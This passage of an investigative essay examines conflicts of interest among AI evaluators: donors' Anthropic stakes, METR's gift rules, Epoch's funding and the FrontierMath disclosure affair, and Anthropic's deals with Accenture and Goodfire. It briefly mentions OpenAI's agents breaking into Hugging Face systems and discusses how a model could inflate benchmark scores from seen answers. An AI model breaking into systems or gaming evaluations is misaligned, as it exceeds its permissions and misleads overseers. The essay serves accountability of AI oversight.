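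Two of these concerns, the hope of a company job and a salary that depends on worried donors, are conflicts of interest in the sense used here. A researcher on $60,000 can have both, so cutting pay would not remove them. Owning shares in the evaluator is another conflict. In *Backend Software Engineer (Research team)*, Apollo Research offered £100,000 to £200,000 plus equity. Such shares give staff a personal stake in Apollo's sales, including any to companies it tests. Transluce, as a nonprofit, has no shares to give, and it told the IRS that it did not tie its leaders' pay to its revenue or earnings.

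A $503,000 salary at a charity raises the question of whether donors' money is being used well. The same sum would employ two and a half researchers at $200,000 each, and a donor might reasonably prefer that. METR could answer that one experienced investigator may find what several junior researchers would miss. US tax law requires charities to keep pay reasonable, but it lets them compare themselves with businesses as well as other charities. The choice of comparison can greatly affect what counts as reasonable. Transluce reported that it compared its salaries with those of similar organisations and discussed them with independent advisers before its board approved the budget. On its careers page, METR compares its pay with that of the richest employers in the industry.

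The pay figures cannot show whether money has changed a finding. Comparing METR's reports from before and after a pay rise would not show this either, because METR's access and the models have also changed. A fairer test would be to give the same evidence to several reviewers with different salaries and funders, and see whether their conclusions varied systematically with salary or funder. Evaluators could do this with published test results, but they would need the company's permission to share confidential evidence with more reviewers.

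## The donors behind evaluation nonprofits

METR is funded almost entirely by donations, so its donors' investments could matter more to its independence than its staff's old shares. In a September post on X, Bass (2026) claimed that Good Ventures Foundation, a charity of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, held more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and that METR depends on the stock's growth. He concluded, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll."

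There is good evidence that Moskovitz moved a large Anthropic stake into a charity, but much less evidence that METR relies on the proceeds. Some of METR's known donors have other links to Anthropic, and several other evaluators depend on Moskovitz's money far more than METR does.

### How outsiders trace a donation

US charities have to tell the IRS who their largest donors are, but most can remove the names from the public copy. METR's Form 990 therefore shows how much it received but not who gave it. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person or family, disclose their grants and investments in their annual return, Form 990-PF. Outsiders trying to identify a nonprofit's donors therefore tend to start with foundations' returns and the grant databases that some funders publish.

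Grant reports often don't reveal the original donor when the money passes through a donor-advised fund. The charity that runs the fund reports the grant but does not have to say which account holder recommended it. Pooled funds cause a similar problem because they mix many people's money before anyone chooses a recipient. Evaluators' donor pages fill some of these gaps, though each evaluator decides how much to disclose.

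### Coefficient Giving and the Moskovitz fortune

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the dominant private funder of AI safety work. It grew out of Good Ventures, the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched in 2011 to give away their Facebook fortune. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported that most of the money so far came from the couple and that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. Open Philanthropy's staff page *Dustin Moskovitz* lists him as a board member.

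Only a small part of this money goes to AI. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter essay, estimated that Coefficient and Good Ventures had directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40% of all the funding it could trace. This estimate is not fully reliable, because the essay later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes, which Pollard's figure rules out. But Coefficient itself has said that it provides a large share of AI safety funding and that the field needs more funders.

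Redwood Research is one of the evaluators that depend on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's grants database records about $25 million for Redwood. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a $36 million grant from Coefficient, about twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024.

A funder this large can shape the field without commenting on any report, because it helps decide which evaluators exist. If an evaluator never gets started, there is no report to check for bias. In May 2026 Coefficient advertised for grantmakers who would look for gaps in the field, recruit founders and start new organisations to fill them. One new hire was expected to direct more than $30 million in the first year. The founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety group, described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to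 convince them", though the founder was not a neutral source, having asked Coefficient for $1 million without success.

### What happened to Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reported that he and Tuna moved the stake, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, but neither the couple nor the foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

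Bass wrote that the Anthropic stake had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. That is plausible, because Anthropic's valuation rose more than twentyfold between March 2025 and its stock market listing in November 2026. The owner of the shares is less certain. Bass named Good Ventures Foundation, but Pollard cited the couple's spokesperson, who referred only to an undisclosed nonprofit. If the foundation owns the shares, its Form 990-PF should list them.

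After the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna should not profit personally when Anthropic's shares rise. But the charity gains, and the causes the couple support may too, so a donor who wants more money for malaria nets or AI safety still has a reason to hope the share price goes up. Barnes's pledge of her OpenAI equity raises the same problem on a far smaller scale. Selling the shares and buying a broad index fund would mostly end the conflict, though a charity that had sold in early 2025 would have missed most of the rise.

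In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found two irrevocable proxies among the papers Anthropic filed for its listing. They give Dario Amodei the votes of two charities that own Anthropic shares. The charities keep their financial interest but can't use those votes to press Anthropic on safety.

The stake could also affect judgments about Anthropic's rivals. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. Redwood's main funder has close ties to a large holding in Anthropic, OpenAI's chief competitor. If those ties influenced Redwood at all, they would push it towards a harsher report on OpenAI.

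### Holden Karnofsky's place at both ends

Holden Karnofsky has a more personal connection to both Coefficient and Anthropic. He co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and joined Anthropic himself in January 2025. He has said publicly that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

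At Anthropic he led the work on a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of safety commitments, which was announced in February 2026. The policy recommends that large AI companies have outside bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported this in March 2026. (Transformer, a news site on AI policy, discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder.) He therefore helped write the rules on who may review Anthropic, although he is a founder of the field's largest donor and his wife is the company's president.

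*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had directly influenced Coefficient's grants, but objected that no mechanism existed to make sure it couldn't. That objection goes too far, because Open Philanthropy published a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, which requires staff who investigate grants to list relevant relationships and update the list at least once a year. The list covers relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and mentors. The legal team then decides what each person must do, which can mean disclosing the relationship to the others who approve the grant, getting an independent reviewer or staying out of the decision. Staff also may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

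The policy still has a gap when the grantee is an evaluator. It asks staff about relationships that may overlap with the grants they handle. A grant officer who is a close friend of the person running an evaluator clearly has to declare it. If the friend instead works at Anthropic and the evaluator tests Anthropic's models, the overlap is less obvious, because Anthropic isn't applying for the grant. The summary also covers the interests of Open Philanthropy's team but not the investments of its main donors, and a grant officer's recusal could not remove a conflict that comes from those investments.

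### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round and has been a non-voting observer on its board. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* named him among the early investors who stood to gain from the listing. How much he still owns is hard to determine. A US company that goes public must disclose the holdings of its directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5% of its shares, but it doesn't have to disclose those of an observer with a smaller stake.

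Tallinn is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for him and other donors to fund. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the fund's total at $150 million since 2019. Both METR and Epoch AI have received money on the fund's recommendation. Any Anthropic shares Tallinn has kept create a more direct conflict than the Moskovitz stake, because he could profit from them himself.

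Tallinn is also the primary funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores twelve AI companies on 65 safety criteria. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on the scoring method. Anthropic regularly ranks first, though SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of about 1.7. The falling score makes simple favouritism less likely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias in the ranking, since every company's score could fall while Anthropic stayed ahead. To test for that, someone would need to score the same companies on the same criteria, without Tallinn's money or Anthropic's advice, and see whether the order changed.

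### Who pays for METR

METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative at the conference organisation TED that brings donors together to support big projects. METR also thanks the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Expa.org and the Packard, Sijbrandij, Astralis and LaCentra-Sumerlin foundations. It has received money from pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which advise donors on where to give. It has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR names David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field and Steve Newman as individual donors, and mentions others from the trading firm Jane Street.

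Coefficient and Good Ventures are not on this list. They may still be donors, since the list ends with "many others" and gives no amounts. But it would be strange for METR to thank several small donors by name and leave out a donor that provided most of its funding. Open Philanthropy did give METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes METR as having deliberately moved away from that source since.

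The Audacious money went to Project Canary, a collaboration between METR and RAND, a large US research organisation that advises governments. RAND has received substantial Open Philanthropy grants for its own work on AI, but the joint project doesn't show that Moskovitz's money reached METR through RAND, since two organisations can share a project without either paying the other. If RAND did pass money on to METR, RAND's tax return should list the grant, but the money could have come from the Audacious donors, Open Philanthropy or someone else. The Audacious Project also combines gifts from several donors, so naming it as the funder doesn't establish whose money METR spent.

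The sources of Longview's money are just as hard to identify. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits Longview with directing $198 million towards reducing AI risk. A grant to METR from a Longview pooled fund could contain money from a retired teacher and from someone with millions of dollars in AI shares, and METR might not know how much came from each.

METR also gets government money. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, is one of its funders, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice on judging the risk of losing control of AI. The European contract provides a small part of METR's income. Public money isn't tied to Anthropic's share price, but governments have interests of their own, such as attracting AI companies or justifying new regulation. Government programmes can also involve private donors. For example, the US National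 Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

These records give little support to Bass's claim. METR is not on Anthropic's payroll, since it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it does use their free tokens. The records also do not show that it depends on Good Ventures. Pew and Packard, old foundations whose fortunes came from oil and computers, would survive if Anthropic collapsed, although Bass argued that many of METR's funders would not.

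But several of METR's donors do have links to Anthropic. Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whose money supports Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same 2021 round as Moskovitz. Jane Street bought some of the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold in 2024. METR's donors there are individuals, not the firm, but the firm's profits may well affect their pay. METR could settle how much these links matter by publishing what share of its budget each large donor provides. If Tallinn and Schmidt together paid for 3% of METR's work, few people would worry. If they paid for 60%, Bass would have been roughly right about the problem despite naming the wrong donor.

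### METR's rule on gifts from company staff

METR has become stricter about gifts from people who work at AI companies. In a fundraising post that probably dates from 2025, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR gave this as an example of its own conflicting incentives. A limit of one half is very loose, since few organisations could lose 40% of their income without cutting staff.

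In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it did not take money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It added that in practice it had followed much stricter limits and had turned down some donations to protect its impartiality. METR now bars gifts that employees of frontier companies make or direct, whatever their rank.

The change will probably cost METR a lot of money. According to estimates that Canelakes (2026) collected for Fortune in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Anthropic's staff have pledged about $23 billion of their shares to charity, and the company's matching scheme would add roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. Karnofsky had already pointed out the conflict this would create, writing that many of Anthropic's employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and "could be a major source of donations"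 for the nonprofits that might review the company. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so evaluators have a few months to settle their rules before the largest sums arrive.

Transformer found that two other organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, had no published policy on gifts from employees of these companies.

METR's rule also has gaps. It does not mention former employees, who may own as many shares as current ones. And a gift counts only if the employee makes or directs it. If an Anthropic engineer gives $5 million to a pooled fund and the fund's managers later choose METR, the engineer hasn't directed the grant. Transformer expected Longview, the Astralis Foundation and similar advisers to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving, and Longview and Astralis already support METR. METR could ask the funds on its list to keep money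 from frontier company staff out of their grants to METR.

A complete ban also turns away company employees, who often understand an evaluator's work better than other donors do. Some would give because they want someone to check their employer. METR has decided that their money is not worth the suspicion it would cause. Refusing this money is easier for an organisation with many other donors than for a new evaluator with two or three.

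### Epoch AI's published grants

Unlike METR, Epoch AI publishes the amounts and dates of donations it receives. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since June 2022. The table totals them by donor.

| Donor to Epoch AI | Total listed, 2022–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million | 96% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $0.65 million | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn, directly | $0.6 million | 1.2% |
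| Likith Govindaiah | $0.4 million | 0.8% |
| Four smaller donors | $0.57 million | 1.1% |

Almost half of the total is a single Coefficient grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. The table leaves out smaller gifts, one Schmidt Sciences grant whose amount Epoch doesn't give, and Epoch's paid work for companies and governments, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's whole income is somewhat below 96% but still very high.

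The records would have supported much more of Bass's claim if he had made it about Epoch. Epoch depends heavily on a funder whose main donors moved a large Anthropic stake into a charity. This conflict matters less for much of Epoch's work, such as estimating how fast data centres are growing, because that work does not involve judging whether Anthropic's models are safe. It matters more when Epoch compares models, because a good benchmark result can help a company sell its products.

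Epoch also invests some of its own money in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It says any gains would give it more to spend in the situations where its work matters most. This makes sense, because an organisation that tracks AI will have more to do if AI grows explosively. But the investments are a direct organisational conflict, because the shares Epoch owns could rise if it publishes a forecast of rapid progress and investors believe it. Epoch discloses the policy, but a reader would need to know which stocks it holds to judge how serious the conflict is.

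Epoch's money comes overwhelmingly from one source, and anyone can see this in a few minutes. METR has a much longer list of donors, but outsiders can't tell whether one of them pays for half its work.

### How a fall in share price could reach an evaluator

Stan argued that outside scrutiny of AI companies was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding would rise and fall with the companies' worth.

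Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $6 billion of stock in one AI company, and gives away 5% of its assets each year. It provides half the $12 million annual budget of an evaluator that tests the company's models. If the company's share price halves, the foundation's stock falls to $3 billion and its total assets to $7 billion, so its annual giving drops from $500 million to $350 million. If it cuts every grant by the same proportion, the evaluator's grant falls from $6 million to $4.2 million. The evaluator loses 15% of its budget, which might mean cutting five or six staff.

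The calculation is s × w × d, where s is the share of the evaluator's budget that comes from the donor, w is the share of the donor's assets in the company's stock, and d is the fall in the share price. In the example, 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. In the next table, the foundation and the $12 million budget stay the same, but the share of the budget that the foundation provides changes.

| Share of budget from the foundation | Loss if the price falls 2% | Loss if the price halves | Loss if the foundation stops giving |
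|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $137,000 | $3.4 million | $11.4 million |
| 50% | $72,000 | $1.8 million | $6 million |
| 10% | $14,000 | $360,000 | $1.2 million |

A single critical report is unlikely to halve a company's value. If it caused a 2% fall, the foundation would lose $120 million on its shares, and the evaluator that gets half its money from the foundation would lose $72,000, which is less than one researcher's salary. The evaluator would lose more than 80 times as much if the report annoyed the foundation enough to end the grant. So if the shares influence a report, it is more likely because the evaluator is considering what it thinks its donor wants than because anyone has calculated the effect on the share price.

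That depends on what the donor wants. Many people who give to AI evaluators hope the evaluators will find problems, and might be more disappointed by an overly cautious report than by a fall in the value of their shares. The sums in the table measure how strong the temptation is, but not whether anyone gives in to it.

The example also assumes that the foundation cuts all its grants equally and at once. Many foundations base their giving on average assets over several years, so a brief fall in share value might barely affect the evaluator. A foundation could also protect its malaria programmes and cut only its AI grants, which would hurt the evaluator much more. And a foundation that can't yet sell its shares may be paying its grants from other money, so a fall would reduce its plans for future grants before it affected current budgets.

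Promised donations can shrink quickly. TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion at around $95 a share, shortly after trading began on November 19, 2026. Canelakes calculated that the same commitments were worth about $144 billion at the closing price of $87.64 two trading days later. The estimate covers a company fund, staff pledges and Anthropic's matching gifts. It leaves out the 80% of their shares that the seven founders have promised to give away, because Anthropic's filing describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable. An evaluator that hired staff this year in expectation of such gifts would be taking a considerable risk.

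Evaluators have already seen one donor's fortune disappear. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety organisations lost about $32 million a year in grants, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. FTX failed because of fraud at the exchange, while its Anthropic shares turned out to be one of its better investments. It had paid $500 million for them, and its estate sold them in stages during 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion.

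Ordinary grant cycles can have an even larger effect on an evaluator's income. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while AI companies' valuations were rising fast. The reason is not in its tax return, but a large grant may have arrived in one year to cover the next few. Redwood kept working by spending its savings, which dropped from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. An evaluator with that much in reserve can survive a bad year and could also risk offending a donor, unlike one that has to ask for a renewal every six months.

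### A study of who funds evaluations

The records above cover a few well-known organisations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, tried to map the whole field. Its researchers identified every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, then matched each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. The resulting map covers 519 evaluations.

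The companies had run 68% of the evaluations in their system cards internally. Roughly 166 evaluations had some outside involvement, and the same few outside organisations appeared in several companies' cards. A donor's conflict of interest can affect only this smaller group. Most of the evidence in system cards comes from the companies' own employees, who have a much stronger tie to the company.

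The outside evaluators' funding came from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers found that it was significantly more concentrated than it would be if grants were handed out at random. For example, suppose ten funders each had an equal chance of supporting any of twenty evaluators, and each evaluator had one funder. Each funder would support two evaluators on average, and the odds that any of them would support twelve or more are less than one in a million, so a pattern like that would need another explanation.

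These evaluators share donors to an unusual extent, so one donor's change of mind could affect many of them at once. Some overlap is expected, because a foundation that employs AI specialists will naturally support several AI evaluators, while most foundations have no interest in the subject. Funding for research on a rare disease would probably show a similar pattern. The overlap doesn't show whether the donors are too close to the AI companies, although the study did find that developers had funded some of the outside evaluators they use.

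The map also covers only what evaluators and funders have disclosed. A donor who gives anonymously through a donor-advised fund would be missing, and an open organisation like Epoch would appear to have more ties than a secretive one. Companies write their own system cards and choose which evaluations to cite, so an independent test that embarrassed a company might never appear in its card. Counting evaluations also gives a quick automated test the same weight as an investigation that took months, so the count is a poor guide to who funds the most influential work.

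### What a line on a funding map establishes

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) maps the links between AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism and evaluators in the twelve-member AI Evaluator Forum. His interactive graph, published on November 28, lets readers trace each link to its source. A simplified version groups everything into billionaires, companies, charities and evaluators. In his reading, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up supposedly independent evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them.

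He warned that the graph was not exhaustive and that he had used AI extensively to help build it, and he said he would welcome corrections. Readers should therefore check a line's source before relying on it.

An accurate line between two organisations or people on a diagram shows only that they had some connection at some time. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, gave METR's predecessor $1.5 million in 2022 and Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026. Each grant would justify a line from the funder to an evaluator, but Epoch's is about fifteen times as large and pays for its current work, while METR's predecessor has probably spent all of its money. To judge a link, a reader needs to know the amount, the date, how much of the recipient's budget it covered and whether the donor could influence the work.

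Links between people vary just as much. Bak-Coleman cites Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight and previously worked at OpenAI and then at Longview. Hedley's career connects an evaluator to a company that evaluators judge. Bak-Coleman also cites Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. This connection between two evaluators might make them less likely to criticise each other, but it doesn't give either an interest in any AI company's success.

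Long chains of links deserve even more caution. In a field with a few hundred specialists and a handful of donors, almost everyone is two or three steps from everyone else. Someone could probably draw a similar graph connecting METR to the AI industry's fiercest opponents. The number of paths between METR and Anthropic would be more informative if Bak-Coleman had compared it with the number in another small technical field, such as aviation safety or nuclear engineering.

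Bak-Coleman anticipated the objection that Moskovitz had moved his stake to a charity and that former employees had sold their shares. He answered that individual actions matter less than the overall structure, and that the public has to be able to see evaluators as independent. He asked readers to imagine BP and Shell in place of the AI companies, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paying the inspectors. Many people would distrust those inspectors, with some reason. But an important difference is that Anthropic neither founded Coefficient nor appoints its board, so Coefficient does not answer to Anthropic the way a foundation set up and funded by an oil company answers to that company.

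Bak-Coleman's argument is stronger when he holds METR to its own standard. METR's conflict-of-interest policy tells staff to imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. METR applies this test to the staff who work on an assessment. Bak-Coleman wants to apply it to donors too, and there is no obvious reason to exempt them. A reasonable outsider would probably not mind if an early Anthropic investor gave METR a few thousand dollars, but would mind a great deal if that investor paid for most of METR's salaries. METR lists its donors but not the amounts they gave, so an outsider can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

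## Money, free model use and investment from AI companies

Most links between evaluators' donors and AI companies are indirect, but some evaluators also receive support from the companies themselves, including fees, investment and free use of models. Only a few of these arrangements are public in any detail, so they can show what goes wrong but not how often. In the best documented case, OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build a mathematics benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems did not know about OpenAI's funding.

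### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve, according to Our World in Data. A model earns a point only if its final answer is right. The problems have to stay secret because a model trained on them could score well without being good at mathematics. Epoch had the contributing mathematicians sign nondisclosure agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email.

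The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI agreed to pay for 300 problems. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owned the problems and could see them, along with most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to tell the public that OpenAI was involved.

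Epoch asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on December 20. OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch published a new version of its FrontierMath paper with a sentence thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch had not mentioned the company in the four earlier versions, and it did not explain in the new sentence that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to solutions.

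In January 2025 a contractor on the project, writing as Meemi, complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known who was paying. Meemi believed that some of the paper's named authors had not known either. People had generally understood that only Epoch would run the benchmark and that no AI company would see the answers. Meemi thought contributors should have been able to consider, before agreeing to take part, whether their work might help a company build more capable models.

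Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing its funder or OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so systematically or named the company. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have refused to sign without the right to tell contributors. Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had always allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. The secrecy clause therefore explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI, but Epoch was responsible for not telling many contributors that an AI company was involved.

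### What the held-out problems could check

Besiroglu also tried to reassure people about o3's score. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch kept a separate set that OpenAI had not seen, to check results independently. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing this set and had not yet verified the 25% score, though he personally believed it was genuine. Epoch then clarified that the set would contain 50 problems, and that OpenAI would own them and see the questions but not the solutions.

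Holding back solutions is a sensible precaution, because a model that does much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the others may have learned some of the answers. However, 50 problems are only enough to detect a large difference. The standard error of a model's score on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is its true success rate. At a success rate of 25%, that is about 6 percentage points on the 50 problems and 3 points on the other 250. Even if both sets were equally hard, the gap between the two scores would have to be around 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a model could gain five points from having seen the answers without anyone noticing.

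OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. Several people in the forum discussion wanted OpenAI to put in writing its promise not to train on the problems. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that this would help much, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept its word, and developers often don't notice what is in their training data. Still, OpenAI would have had more to lose if an employee later revealed that it had broken a written promise.

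The held-out problems don't address Meemi's other concern, that the benchmark might speed up AI development. OpenAI could test many small experimental models on FrontierMath and base its next large model on the design that did best, without training on any of the problems. That model might really be better at mathematics, and it would then also do better on the held-out set. One participant argued that a hard, high-quality benchmark is scarcer than training data and more useful to a developer for this reason. Another thought FrontierMath was probably still good for the world, because it let the public see how fast AI was improving, but agreed that Epoch had been wrong to conceal the arrangement.

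### How much OpenAI paid, and what Epoch changed

One participant in the discussion estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, based on the pay in Epoch's job adverts and a fee of $300 to $1,000 per problem. The participant assumed about 1,000 problems, but OpenAI commissioned 300. For 300 problems, the same method gives roughly $190,000 to $1.1 million, or 5% to 28% of the $4.1 million grant that Epoch received from Open Philanthropy in April 2024. These figures estimate Epoch's costs, and OpenAI may have paid more. Epoch could have survived without the contract, but it might not have built the benchmark.

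OpenAI was also likely to be a repeat customer. By January 2025 it had commissioned harder problems, so Epoch had a reason to keep it happy while deciding how much to disclose. Epoch held back information that readers needed to interpret a score OpenAI had measured itself, though there is no sign in this case that Epoch changed a score to please OpenAI.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started, and to disclose both publicly. Its funding page now lists the companies that have paid for its work. OpenAI is still one of them. In 2026, it commissioned an audit of FrontierMath's data and a tool for checking answers to a related set of unsolved problems. Google DeepMind paid Epoch that year to evaluate its AI mathematician on FrontierMath, even though its competitor OpenAI had commissioned the core of the benchmark. xAI paid for model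 evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic paid for a small pilot in 2024.

The page gives the year and subject of each job but not the price, and it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Readers can therefore see that OpenAI is a client but not how much money Epoch would lose if OpenAI stopped hiring it. Epoch publishes the amounts of its larger donations, so it could presumably do the same for contracts if its clients agreed.

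### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

Anthropic was much more open about paying Accenture, a large consulting firm, to evaluate it. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to give independent evaluators more access. Six days later, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's safeguards, assess whether its models behave as intended, and red-team them (attack them to find weaknesses).

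Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said the money should ideally come from a pooled fund or a government, but that it would pay directly because neither existed yet. In a pooled fund, several companies pay in and someone else chooses the evaluators, so an evaluator has less reason to please any one company. Anthropic could not have set up government funding alone, but it could have tried to start a pool with other developers, which might have taken many months.

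Accenture had close business ties to Anthropic long before this. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a part of Accenture that helps other businesses use Claude. Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its models. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

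These ties are probably a bigger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in equal payments over five years, Accenture would receive $200 million a year. That is at least nineteen times what METR spent in 2024, but only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so losing it would have little effect on the firm. But if Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture's own customers might cancel projects that use Claude, and Accenture would have trained thousands of people to sell a product that fewer businesses wanted.

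Accenture also has reasons to be strict. It uses Claude heavily in its own work and could anger clients if it recommended a model that then caused serious harm. Because Accenture is such a large customer, Anthropic would find it awkward to punish the firm for a harsh report. A small evaluator would have much less protection. Still, a buyer mostly cares whether Claude is reliable enough for office work, while Faculty also has to judge whether Anthropic's models might evade human control, which even a model that is excellent for Accenture's clients could do.

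In an October post, Anthropic listed Accenture among its evaluators and said that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. Accenture as a whole easily meets that condition, but Faculty may not, because a contract that is trivial for Accenture could pay for a large part of Faculty's work. The condition also does not cover a firm that could survive without Anthropic but still earns more when Claude sells well.

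Accenture could reduce the conflict by keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from the staff who sell Claude, and by not letting Claude sales affect the evaluators' pay or promotion. It could also publish what it earns from Anthropic and from Claude-related work. If Faculty evaluated five developers, it would have less reason to fear losing any one of them, although it would also know that developers can tell each other which evaluators are easiest to work with. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026), a story based on Reuters' text, reported that Accenture and Anthropic both plan to make similar arrangements with others.

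### Anthropic's investment in Goodfire

In April 2025 Anthropic invested in a $50 million funding round for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman pointed out the overlap and noted that the public announcements confirm the investment and the assessment agreement, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

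It is also unclear whether Anthropic still owns its shares in Goodfire. If it does, the size of the stake and any rights attached to it matter a great deal. An investor with 1% of a company and no board seat has little influence, while one with 15% and a say in future fundraising could obstruct the managers' plans. Anthropic's percentage would normally have shrunk each time Goodfire sold new shares to other investors. OpenAI could have learned of the investment from Goodfire's announcement, so it presumably either judged the stake harmless or arranged some protection.

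Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, not the other way round, so a Goodfire employee does not get richer when Anthropic's share price rises. But Goodfire might want to please Anthropic, perhaps because it hopes for more investment, and that would push it towards a harsher report on OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. Goodfire's hope of keeping OpenAI as a client would push it towards a gentler report. An outsider who doesn't know the terms of either deal can't tell which incentive is stronger.

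OpenAI has a separate concern, because embedded assessors see confidential information and its competitor Anthropic owns, or has owned, part of Goodfire. Goodfire can address that risk by keeping its shareholders away from assessment work and contractually forbidding staff to pass on confidential information. Readers of Goodfire's reports mainly need a short statement of who owns how much of the company and whether Anthropic has any say in its management. Goodfire and Anthropic could provide that without revealing anything about OpenAI.

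### Free tokens, equipment and office space

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it acknowledges using "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes has named this free access as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. She wrote that companies let METR use their models for free in its evaluations, and that several also do so for research unrelated to any particular evaluation.

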